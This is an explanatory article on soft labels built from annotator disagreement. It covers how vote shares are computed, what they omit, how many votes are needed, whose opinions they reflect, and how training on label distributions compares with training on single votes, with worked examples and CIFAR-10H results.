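# Soft labels from annotator disagreement: what per-item label distributions capture and what they erase

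## What a soft label is and why datasets keep disagreement

A soft label records how people split when they label the same piece of data for machine learning. For example, ten people might judge whether an online comment is offensive, with seven saying it is and three saying it is not. A dataset builder can store these judgements in three forms.

| Form | What the dataset holds for this comment |
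|---|---|
| Hard label | offensive |
| Soft label | offensive 0.7, not offensive 0.3 |
| Annotator-level labels | A1: offensive; A2: offensive; A3: not offensive; and so on to A10 |

The comment is the item, and the ten readers are annotators. They come from the annotator pool, which is everyone whose votes make up the dataset's labels. A hard label is one label per item, usually the majority vote, and researchers call it a gold label when they treat it as the truth. A soft label gives every possible label a probability, here its share of the votes. Annotator-level labels are the individual votes, each with a code for the person who cast it. The ten votes determine the soft label, and the soft label determines the hard one, but neither step can be reversed. The soft label also omits the number of voters, since seventy votes against thirty would also give (0.7, 0.3).

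Entropy puts the amount of disagreement into a single number. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of votes for label k, then

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, the seven-to-three split 0.88, and an even split between two labels 1. With more than two labels the maximum is higher, so some researchers divide by it to keep the scale from 0 to 1, as *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) does for images. With few annotators, only a few values are possible. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a sarcasm dataset with three annotators per text, the share of votes for "sarcastic" can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and every split text has the same entropy, about 0.92. Entropy also doesn't show which label got more votes, so seven to three and three to seven have the same value.

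Suppose the same ten people judge a second comment and again split seven to three. Each comment has the vote share (0.7, 0.3), which is its marginal distribution. The joint distribution gives the share of annotators who chose each combination of labels across the two comments. If the same three people dissented both times, 70% of the annotators chose "offensive" twice and 30% chose "not offensive" twice. If three different people dissented on the second comment, only 40% chose "offensive" twice, and 30% fall into each of the two mixed combinations. The marginals are the same in both cases, so annotator identifiers are needed to tell which one occurred.

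### From observer error to human label variation

The oldest widely used method treats the dissenting votes as errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their model assumes that each item has exactly one true category. It gives each annotator a table with the probability of each answer for each true category, such as how often that person answers "offensive" when the item is not offensive. The algorithm estimates the true categories from the tables, then the tables from the estimated categories, and repeats until the estimates settle. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* sets out the model in modern notation.

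The result is again a probability for each label, but now it is the probability that the label is the item's one true label, not the share of annotators who chose it. Suppose that all ten annotators are right 80% of the time, that they err independently, and that both labels are equally common. Each vote for "offensive" multiplies the odds that it is the true label by four, and each vote against divides them by four. Seven votes against three give odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of 0.996, although the share of annotators who chose "offensive" is only 0.7.

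Combining annotators' labels into a single label works well where a true answer exists. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) looked at data from Phrase Detectives, an online game whose players decide, among other things, whether a noun phrase introduces something new or refers back to something already mentioned. On the items that experts had also labelled, majority vote matched the expert label about 90% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method 98%.

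Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected the assumption that interpretation tasks have one true answer. They had asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence reported that kidney patients given gadolinium agents showed signs of a particular disease, some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not distinguish the two either. Aroyo and Welty therefore kept the vote counts and used their spread to measure how unclear each sentence was. One sentence received all 13 votes for a single relation, while the next had 12 votes spread over five options. They wrote that disagreement is "not noise but signal". They also found that making guidelines more precise removed disagreement without improving quality, because annotators then had to make choices they might not believe in.

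They acknowledged that a split could also mean a worker was doing a bad job. They looked for such workers by comparing each person's answers with everyone else's across many sentences, which requires the individual votes. Someone who regularly disagreed with the crowd and agreed with no other worker counted as low quality.

By 2021 there was enough work in this vein for Uma and colleagues to survey it and compare the methods on six datasets. They found disagreement even in tasks that look objective. Annotators had given more than one part of speech to 48% of the words in one dataset, and when ten linguists judged ten of its items, they disagreed on eight. The survey sorts the methods into four families:

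- reduce the votes to one label
- remove or down-weight the items on which people disagree most
- train directly on the votes or on soft labels, with a loss that compares two distributions
- combine hard labels with information about the disagreement

Uma and colleagues deliberately left subjective tasks out of their experiments, so their results apply more to blurred images and ambiguous pronouns than to offensive comments.

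The current name for the phenomenon, "human label variation", comes from Plank's *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (2022). It means plausible variation in annotation, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the competing views cannot all hold. Usage is not settled, though. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, count inattention and poor task design as part of "label variation and disagreement", so their term includes errors that Plank excludes. Their survey covers perspectivism, which tries to model different people's points of view and so usually needs annotator-level labels. Plank also asks researchers to release these labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset.

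Practice has changed more slowly. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven major venues. They argue that researchers working within the "ground truth" paradigm still treat human disagreement as technical noise.

People keep soft labels for two reasons, which rest on different views of what the correct answer is. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) assumes that each item has one correct label, so a soft label of (0.7, 0.3) is evidence about something annotators see imperfectly. It uses soft labels to train a better classifier for the correct label and tests the classifier on items where annotators largely agree. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of annotations is itself the correct target.

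### Other distributions with the same name

Papers also use "soft label" for distributions that don't come from votes, such as probabilities requested from an annotator. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes soft labels formed implicitly, by pooling hard votes, from those elicited explicitly from annotators.

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 participants for probabilities directly. For each small photograph they saw, participants named the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category, and marked any that were impossible. Collins and colleagues then averaged the answers for each image. They argue against using votes with a thought experiment in which every annotator is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another. If asked for a single label, all the annotators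 choose the first category, so the vote share is (1, 0) and its entropy is zero, even though each annotator was nearly undecided. Averaging their stated probabilities instead gives (0.51, 0.49).

The offensive comment can mislead in the opposite way. If seven people are certain that it is offensive and three are certain that it is not, the label is (0.7, 0.3) even though no one is in doubt. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found something close to this when annotators judged whether a statement follows from a text or an image and rated their own confidence on a six-point scale. Confidence was highest where everyone agreed, but it stayed fairly high on items that split the annotators. For Collins and colleagues' images, the entropy of the stated probabilities correlated at about 0.6 with the entropy of an earlier set of votes, so the two are related but not interchangeable. Sampling error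 may explain some of the difference, since about six people described each image and about 51 had voted on it.

Soft labels can also come from a model. In distillation, a small "student" network learns from a larger "teacher" by training on the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the labels. The training arithmetic can be the same as for human votes, but the numbers have a different origin. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) distinguishes annotator distributions, which encode the ambiguity of the task, from a teacher's confidence. If a teacher gives a comment 0.7 for "offensive", that doesn't mean 70% of annotators chose that label.

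### Where disagreement comes from

In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of 117 papers on language data, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and count mistakes among the annotator factors. It helps to consider mistakes separately, since they call for the opposite treatment from labels that reflect an annotator's sincere view.

Disagreement may come from the item itself, and Uma and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. An ambiguous item has several clear readings. In one recorded dialogue, a speaker asks for an engine to be hooked up to a boxcar and for "it" to be sent to Corning, and "it" could mean either one. A difficult item, such as a photograph 32 pixels wide that shows either a cat or a deer, has one right answer that people cannot make out. Missing context belongs here too.

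Task design covers the instructions, the set of labels and the interface. LabelMe, a collection of photographs, had separate categories for "inside city", "street" and "tall building", although a city street may well have a tall building on it. Uma and colleagues kept the same photographs and annotators but merged the eight categories into three, and the majority vote then matched the gold label in 95% of cases, up from 77%. Xu and Jurgens note that finer rating scales also produce more variation than a yes-or-no question.

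Annotators also differ in perspective, meaning a lasting pattern of judgement that a person or group holds across many items. Xu and Jurgens report studies linking personality to lenient rating and moral values to judgements of offensiveness. They treat group attributes such as gender, race, age and politics separately from individual leanings, and the evidence on groups is uneven. Political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxicity, but demographic attributes do not consistently explain annotators' choices for word similarity, sentiment or inference between sentences.

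Mistakes include slips, misunderstandings, fatigue and careless clicking for pay. Uma and colleagues cite estimates that annotator error caused 15% of the disagreements in one corpus, 25% in another, and 30% of those on difficult items in a third. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time, but that is not a pure error rate, because people may also change their answers when an item is ambiguous. Researchers also classify mistakes differently. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which also uses three sources of disagreement, puts low-quality annotator performance under annotation design, along with unclear guidelines.

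Across the sources in their list, Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation, which a model can in principle learn, from random variation. They concede that the sources cannot always be separated clearly. The same text may be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another, and an ambiguous phrase may divide annotators by background.

Any source on the list could produce the seven-to-three split. The comment may be sarcastic, so that readers differ over what it means. The guidelines may not specify whether swearing counts as offensive. Three annotators may apply a higher threshold to every comment, or three may have clicked the wrong button. The soft label is (0.7, 0.3) in each case. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) makes the same point using three collections of emotion labels, showing that very different sets of annotations can produce the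 same vote shares. Anyone deciding what to collect, keep and train on therefore needs to know which of these sources can be distinguished from vote shares, and what other data would separate the rest.

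## Turning votes into a label distribution

If seven of ten annotators choose an answer, dividing the votes gives that answer a probability of 0.7. The result depends on choices about the formula, how many people vote, which answers they can give, and who they are. Each of these choices can shift the label by more than the differences between items that a model is supposed to learn.

### From counts to probabilities

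The standard method is to normalise, which means dividing each label's votes by the total. Some researchers use a softmax instead. This function raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each number and then divides by the sum of the results. If c<sub>k</sub> is the number of votes for label k, the two formulas are

normalised: c<sub>k</sub> / Σ c<sub>j</sub>  softmax: e<sup>c<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>c<sub>j</sub></sup>

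For the comment with seven votes against three, normalising gives 0.70, and applying the softmax to the raw counts gives 0.98. A researcher who first converts the votes to shares and then applies the softmax gets 0.60. The table shows the probability of "offensive" under each method for four votes. The last column gives the probability when half a vote is added to each label before normalising.

| Votes for and against | Normalised | Softmax of counts | Softmax of shares | Half a vote added |
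|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 70–30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With two labels, the softmax of vote counts depends only on the size of the lead, so votes of 2–1 and 51–50 both give the leading label 0.73. Collecting more votes on a contested item usually pushes the target towards a hard label. The softmax of vote shares makes the target too soft, since even a unanimous vote gives the chosen label only 0.73 with two labels, or 0.23 with ten.

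A softmax gives every label some probability, even if nobody chose it, which may keep a model from becoming overconfident. Adding a fraction of a vote to each label (a pseudo-count) has the same effect, and its influence shrinks as the number of real votes grows. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using data in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on ten votes per item, with a third of a vote added to each of the three labels, came almost as close to the human distribution as one trained on all 100 votes.

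The choice of formula can affect how well the finished model performs. In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) trained the same language model on differently built soft labels for four tasks, then tested it on data from other sources. The softmax of counts worked well for judging whether one text follows from another and for finding medical relations. It did worse on parts of speech and much worse on toxicity, where plain vote shares also did badly. No formula was best on all four tasks, so performance elsewhere is a weak reason to choose one. If the label is supposed to mean "the share of annotators who chose this", only normalising the counts gives that number.

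Published systems use softmax, but it can be hard to tell whether they apply it to vote counts or vote shares. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for hate speech, abuse, irony and stance on softmax labels, with an average of three to five votes per item. They write that the softmax converts the annotators' discrete labels, and later that it is applied to the classifier's outputs. Neither passage specifies counts or shares, so a 3–0 vote could have become 0.95 (from counts) or 0.73 (from shares). They credit the method to a 2020 paper by Uma and others, but Wright and Augenstein cite that paper for plain normalisation, so the citation doesn't settle the question. Anyone who reuses soft labels should therefore look for the raw counts and recompute the labels from them.

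### How many votes

Normalised shares still carry sampling error. Suppose a proportion p of a large pool would call a comment offensive, and count each vote as 1 or 0. The variance of one randomly chosen person's vote is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the vote share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five votes, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. With five votes, we can barely distinguish a comment that 60% of people find offensive from one that 40% do. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

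Votes from three annotators, a common number, can badly misrepresent opinion on an item. If opinion is split evenly between two labels, all three annotators will choose the same label one time in four (2 × (½)³), and the vote will be 2–1 the rest of the time. The reverse error is about as likely. If nine people in ten agree on an item, at least one of three annotators will dissent 27% of the time.

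Vote shares are right on average, but the entropy calculated from them is too low on average, because small samples make people look more united than they are. For the evenly split item, the true entropy is 1, but the average is 0.69 with three votes and 0.92 with ten. It is therefore unsafe to compare the entropy of items that received different numbers of votes. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three randomly drawn votes had a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty.

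Kohli trained models on the same data with 3 to 100 votes per item and measured how much of the improvement over hard labels each number of votes gave. Three votes gave 81% of the improvement in matching the human distribution, and ten gave 91%. For ranking items by how much people disagree about them, three votes gave only 51%, and twenty gave 89%. The first measure depends mostly on the most popular label, whose share a few votes estimate fairly well, while ranking also depends on the smaller shares. A test on chatbot safety ratings showed the same pattern. The exact thresholds may not carry over to tasks with more labels, and the models had some advantage because the data used to decide when to stop training always had the full set of votes.

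*Distributions In, Distributions Out* found that soft labels helped even on a politeness dataset with about 6.7 votes per item. It argues that the benefit grows with more votes, but it bases this on a comparison of different datasets. Soft labels raised the correlation between model and human entropy by 24% on the politeness data and by 119% on a dataset with 100 votes per item, but the gap between the predicted and human distributions shrank slightly more on the politeness data (16% against 13%). Kohli's design provides better evidence because it varies the number of votes on the same items.

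A simple precaution is to store the number of votes with the share. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of label that accounts for the number of votes by giving a distribution over the possible vote shares. With half a vote added to each label, this distribution has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.13 for a 7–3 vote, compared with 0.70 and 0.05 for a 70–30 vote. Gruber and colleagues consider this the least studied kind of label.

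### More items or more votes per item

An annotation project with 3,000 votes can collect three votes on each of 1,000 items or thirty on each of 100. Studies reach different conclusions about which is better, largely because they use the data for different purposes.

Consider first an average over items, such as how often people find a chatbot's answers acceptable. Let σ²<sub>item</sub> be the variance between items and σ²<sub>vote</sub> the variance between votes on the same item. With N items, K votes on each, different people every time and a total budget B = N × K, the variance of the average is

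σ²<sub>item</sub>/N + σ²<sub>vote</sub>/(NK) = (Kσ²<sub>item</sub> + σ²<sub>vote</sub>)/B

This is smallest at K = 1, so it is best to collect one vote each on as many items as possible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found empirically that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise treats the best split between items and votes per item as dependent on the objective. Under some of its assumptions, using more items is better when the budget is large and the comparison is binary.

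One vote per item is useless, however, if the distribution itself is the target, because every soft label would be (1, 0) or (0, 1). In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated test data based on five real datasets to find how many votes a statistical test needs to distinguish two simulated models, one that answers exactly as the human pool would and one that answers slightly differently. On every dataset, 1,000 votes or fewer in total were enough with at least one metric, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always meant more than ten votes per item. Metrics that compare whole distributions gained most from extra votes. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had already reported cases where as many as 100 votes per item made the best use of a fixed budget.

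Those simulations drew independent votes for each item, but in practice the same people label many items. If the same K people label everything, the variance above gains a term, σ²<sub>person</sub>/K, for how much people differ in general strictness. Adding items doesn't reduce this term. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the exercise while tracking who cast each vote. On a set of toxicity ratings, the votes needed to separate two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, though one vote per item was still the best split. On chatbot safety ratings, the best number of votes per item for comparing vote shares rose from 40 to 100. A budget that assumes every vote comes from a new person will often be too small.

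All of this concerns test data. For training on soft labels, the best balance between more items and more votes per item is still an open question, since Kohli varied the votes but kept the items fixed. Some evidence suggests that extra votes quickly become less useful. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) predicted one annotator's choice of emotion for a line of dialogue from the other annotators' choices. In all three datasets, a second annotator's vote improved the prediction only a third to two-fifths as much as the first.

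The votes needn't be spread evenly, either. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide people, which requires predicting which items those are. Wen and colleagues used rules to allocate extra votes when forecasting the votes on the next line of dialogue. The rules beat an even spread on two collections and brought no gain on the third.

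### What the form lets people answer

Suppose that four of ten annotators consider a comment offensive, two consider it inoffensive and four would accept either label, perhaps because it is a crude joke between friends. If the form allows only one answer, those four have to choose. If three of them pick "offensive", the result is the familiar 7–3 split. If all four pick "not offensive", the split is 4–6 and the majority label flips, although nobody's opinion has changed. The vote share alone doesn't show how many people would have accepted both labels.

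Gruber and colleagues argue that when the answer annotators can give doesn't match the kind of label the task calls for, the mismatch adds uncertainty that more analysis cannot remove. Variation in the votes therefore doesn't necessarily reflect variation in people's views.

When people can tick several labels, the labels' shares can add up to more than 1. If eight out of ten people tick "offensive" and six tick "not offensive", the shares are 0.8 and 0.6. The dataset builder could split each person's vote equally among the labels they ticked, giving (0.60, 0.40), or divide each label's ticks by the total number of ticks, giving (0.57, 0.43). The second rule gives more weight to people who tick more labels. If the labels can apply together, as with anger and sadness, keeping a separate yes-or-no share for each is cleaner. Researchers sometimes discard answers with several labels. Wen and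 colleagues, for example, kept only the lines from a collection of emotional dialogues for which three annotators had each chosen a single emotion from a list of six. This excludes every line where an annotator felt that two were needed.

On ordinal scales, such as 1 to 5 for offensiveness, the distance between answers matters too. A group split evenly between 1 and 2 has the same entropy as a group split evenly between 1 and 5. Variance separates these cases (0.25 against 4), but it doesn't show whether people take opposite sides. If 3 is neutral, people take opposite sides in an even split between 2 and 4 but not in one between 3 and 5, and both splits have a variance of 1. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* proposes an "Opposition Index" to measure this opposition, and finds that models often underestimate it.

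Converting a scale to two labels discards the distances between ratings. In ConvAbuse, a collection of conversations with chatbots, annotators used a scale from −3 for the most severe abuse to 1 for none, with 0 for ambivalence. Muscato and colleagues explain that earlier studies reduced this scale to abuse or no abuse. Mild and severe abuse then get the same label, and ambivalent answers have to be assigned to one of the two.

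Ambivalence also differs from not knowing and from not answering. Of ten annotators, five might answer "offensive", two "not offensive" and two "cannot tell", while one skips the question. The share for "offensive" is then 0.71 among those who took a side, 0.56 if "cannot tell" counts as an answer, and 0.50 if everything other than "offensive" counts as a "no". Tick boxes can cause this last conversion by accident, because an empty box may mean that the annotator rejected the label or never considered it. The emotion data discussed later has the same ambiguity. A form with an explicit "cannot tell" option avoids it, provided that the dataset stores skipped questions separately.

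### Asking each person for probabilities

Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on probabilities stated by about six people per image. These classifiers performed about as well as those trained on about 51 ordinary votes per image. The advantage was clearest with one annotator per image, where an ordinary vote gives only a hard label.

The method needed fewer annotators but more total time per image. Each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary vote, so six people's answers took about 190 seconds per image, while 51 people's votes took about 90. Collins and colleagues acknowledge the extra time. The method makes most sense where annotators are scarce, for instance when only a few specialists can read a medical scan.

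The resulting distribution also depends partly on the researchers' choices. If someone gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers have to decide how to assign the other 10%. Collins and colleagues spread it either over all the remaining categories or only over those that the person hadn't marked as impossible. They asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond, so the answers mix a person's own doubt with a guess about other people. Participants may also differ in what they mean by 50%.

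A simpler form might keep much of the benefit. Collins and colleagues also used their data to simulate a form on which people choose the two most likely categories without giving probabilities. The models did slightly worse on most measures, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the results. By their rough estimate, six such answers would take 77 seconds, less time than the 51 ordinary votes. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) similarly pairs each hard label with just one further piece of information about the other labels, on the grounds that people often find it hard to state accurate probabilities.

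### Whose opinion the label estimates

Even a perfectly designed form with a thousand votes per item measures only the opinion of the people who fill it in. If the pool contains groups that judge differently, the expected vote share is

p = Σ w<sub>g</sub> p<sub>g</sub>

where w<sub>g</sub> is group g's share of the pool and p<sub>g</sub> the proportion of that group choosing the label. Suppose 90% of group A and 40% of group B would call the comment offensive. A pool with 60% from A gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. With equal numbers from both groups the result is 0.65, and with only 10% from A it is 0.45, so that the majority label becomes "not offensive". The comment and the opinions within each group are the same throughout.

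If the dataset records each voter's group, a researcher can reweight the votes afterwards to match the people who will use the system. When there are few votes, this can make the estimate less precise. With six votes from A and four from B, the standard error of the share is about 0.12. Reweighting to a population that is 80% B raises it to about 0.20, because the four votes from B then get 80% of the weight. Reweighting also cannot account for the views of a group that nobody recruited.

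The toxicity data used by Wright and Augenstein show how large such effects might be. Another team had collected new labels for 25,500 online comments from annotators chosen partly because they identified as African American or LGBTQ. Wright and Augenstein trained a model on the majority votes of these annotators and tested it against the original crowd's labels. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was almost 20 points lower than that of a model trained on the original crowd's labels. The change of annotators may not explain the whole drop, because the two rounds of annotation may have differed in other ways. Still, a model can score poorly simply because its training and test labels come from different pools of annotators.

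Quality checks also change the pool of annotators. The dataset with 51 votes per image excludes anyone who matched the official labels less than 75% of the time. This removes careless workers, but also people who honestly see blurred images differently, so the remaining votes show more agreement. Collins and colleagues excluded nobody for low accuracy alone. Their participants put the official label first for 84% of images, compared with 95% for the earlier annotators, but most of their images were ones the earlier votes had shown to be ambiguous. Asking people to validate labels in a second round, covered later, targets mistakes more directly.

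Whether a label distribution needs to represent people outside the annotator pool depends on its use. In the chatbot safety data that Pandita and colleagues analysed, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. The vote shares therefore describe those raters' votes with no sampling error, but how well they estimate what the public considers safe depends on how the raters were recruited. For that use, the recruitment criteria, the exclusion rules and the number of people removed are as necessary to the dataset as the votes.

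## Training a model on label distributions

A classifier gives every label a probability, so its output already has the same form as a soft label. Model builders can therefore train on soft labels without changing the model or the usual loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from its target.

### The loss and its gradient

If p is an item's soft label and q is the model's prediction, the cross-entropy loss is

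H(p, q) = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log q<sub>k</sub>

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to a label that many annotators chose. With a hard label, the sum reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the winning label. Training software uses natural logarithms, so the entropy of a seven-to-three vote is 0.61 here, compared with 0.88 on the earlier base-2 scale.

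Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub> / q<sub>k</sub>)

H(p) is the entropy of the votes, so it stays the same throughout training. The rest of the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prediction q is from the vote shares p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss on a contested item is therefore H(p), not zero, and a model reaches it by predicting the vote shares exactly. Swapping p and q can change the KL divergence, but it is still zero only when q = p.

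To see how training changes a prediction, we need the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the model's raw scores on the loss. The model computes a score z<sub>k</sub> for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so log q<sub>k</sub> = z<sub>k</sub> − log Σ e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>. Since the vote shares add up to 1, the loss becomes

H(p, q) = log Σ e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> − Σ p<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub>

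The derivative of the first term with respect to z<sub>k</sub> is q<sub>k</sub>, and the derivative of the second is p<sub>k</sub>. The gradient on each score is therefore q<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>, the prediction minus the target. Training moves each score in the direction opposite its gradient.

Suppose a model gives the seven-to-three comment a 0.9 probability of being offensive, so that p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.9, 0.1). The table shows the effect of each kind of label. The prediction after one step is for a step that changes each score by the size of its gradient.

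| | Soft label (0.7, 0.3) | Majority label (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Part due to the entropy of the label | 0.61 | 0 |
| Part due to KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Gradient on the score for "offensive" | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Prediction after one step | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Prediction with the lowest loss | 0.7 | 1 |

If 70% of annotators chose a label and the model gives it a probability above 0.7, training on the soft label lowers that probability towards 0.7, while training on the majority label raises it towards 1. The probability never reaches 1 with finite scores, so the gradient shrinks but doesn't disappear. Continued training on majority labels therefore keeps making the model more confident about its training items, including those that annotators disagreed on.

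A model can't adjust each item's prediction separately, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose it cannot tell 100 comments apart, and that 60% of annotators labeled each of 70 comments "offensive", while 40% did so for each of the other 30. With majority labels, the best single prediction is 0.7, the share of comments with an "offensive" majority. With soft labels it is 0.54, the share of all votes for "offensive". A model trained on majority labels can therefore also give moderate probabilities, but they describe how often the majority votes "offensive" rather than what share of annotators do.

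### One vote at a time

A model can also learn the vote shares from hard labels, provided that those labels are individual votes. Suppose that each time training reaches an item, it draws one of the item's votes at random and uses it as a hard label. It draws label k with probability p<sub>k</sub>, and the loss is then −log q<sub>k</sub>. Averaged over the possible draws, the loss is

E[−log q<sub>y</sub>] = Σ p<sub>k</sub> (−log q<sub>k</sub>) = H(p, q)

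where y is the label drawn. This is exactly the soft-label loss. The gradients agree on average as well. For the comment above, 70% of draws give "offensive" and a gradient of −0.1 on its score, while 30% give "not offensive" and a gradient of +0.9. The average is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2, as in the table.

*Same Target, Different Basins* gives this proof and also derives the variance of the individual gradients. With two labels, the gradient on each score has variance p(1 − p), the same as the variance of a single vote given earlier. Drawing single votes therefore adds noise to training, most of it on the items that divide people.

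A dataset builder can also store every vote as its own row, a method that researchers call repeated labelling. The comment then appears ten times, seven times as "offensive" and three times as "not offensive". If item i has n<sub>i</sub> votes, its rows contribute a total loss of

n<sub>i</sub> × H(p<sub>i</sub>, q<sub>i</sub>)

The equality is exact because it involves no random draws. If every item has the same number of votes, the separate rows and the soft labels give every model the same loss, up to a constant factor. If vote counts differ, training on separate rows gives an item with 100 votes ten times the weight of an item with ten, unless the model builder divides each row's weight by n<sub>i</sub>.

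Without annotator identifiers, separate rows for each annotation record only each item's vote counts. Like a soft label, they can't show whether the same people dissented on several items. A model trained on these rows therefore can't learn that some annotators apply a stricter standard throughout, unlike the annotator-level models discussed later.

### Testing the equivalence on photographs

Two training methods with the same expected loss can produce different models, because training takes a limited number of steps and the noise affects which model it reaches. *Same Target, Different Basins* tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 votes per image.

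CIFAR-10H covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements of these images from online workers. Each worker sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten category names. Every twentieth trial showed an obvious image as an attention check. The 75% accuracy rule mentioned earlier applied only to these checks, so it did not exclude workers for seeing the blurred images differently. It removed 14 of 2,571 people. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, since people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects.

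For the 2026 experiment, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used only these 10,000 images, with 80% for training and 20% for evaluation. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, from scratch for 200 passes through the data and changed only how it received the votes. One version trained on soft labels. Another trained on one vote per image, drawn at random at the start of every pass. A further version, "multipass", shuffled each image's votes once and then went through them in order, one per pass, which uses every vote without enlarging the dataset.

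They also trained networks on three targets that don't use the vote shares: the majority label; label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability from the majority label to the other labels on every image; and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives the cross-entropy against the full set of human votes, accuracy, and the correlation between prediction entropy and vote entropy. About 0.15 of each cross-entropy is the entropy of the votes, which no model can remove.

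| Training target | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.39 |
| Random vote on each pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.39 |
| Votes in turn (multipass) | 0.494 | 87.1% | 0.40 |
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Votes drawn from another image's soft label | 2.297 | 12.0% | −0.01 |

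With all the votes available, soft labels and single votes gave practically the same results, as expected from the proof. The differences among the top three rows are no larger than chance would produce. The figures for multipass and the last row are averages over five training runs, and the other figures are averages over ten.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then simulated sparser data by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the full distribution. Training on single votes now did slightly better than training on soft labels. With five votes, the cross-entropy was 0.586 for soft labels, 0.560 for random votes and 0.565 for multipass. With ten votes, it was 0.579, 0.549 and 0.537, respectively. Single votes did better in all twelve comparisons, which included a repeat of multipass with the votes in a different order, and all five training runs agreed in nine of them.

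The evidence for this advantage is still thin, so it is a weak reason to prefer single votes. None of the twelve differences passes a correction for multiple comparisons, though with only five runs none could have. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539), which shows how much the results vary between sets of runs. Single votes helped more on images where the sampled shares were far from the full distribution, but the correlation was only about 0.05 to 0.16. A network may fit the sampling errors in a soft label too closely when it trains on the same numbers 200 times, and changing the label on each pass may make this harder. The sparse data also came from simulations on a single collection of photographs. Other researchers compared repeated labelling with soft labels on text, and neither method was consistently better, as described below.

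Changing the labels during training matters. When the researchers kept each randomly drawn vote for five passes, the cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.546. It reached 0.605 with ten passes and 0.669 with fifty, not far from the result for majority labels. The longer a network trains on the same vote, the more closely it can fit that vote as if it were the item's only label.

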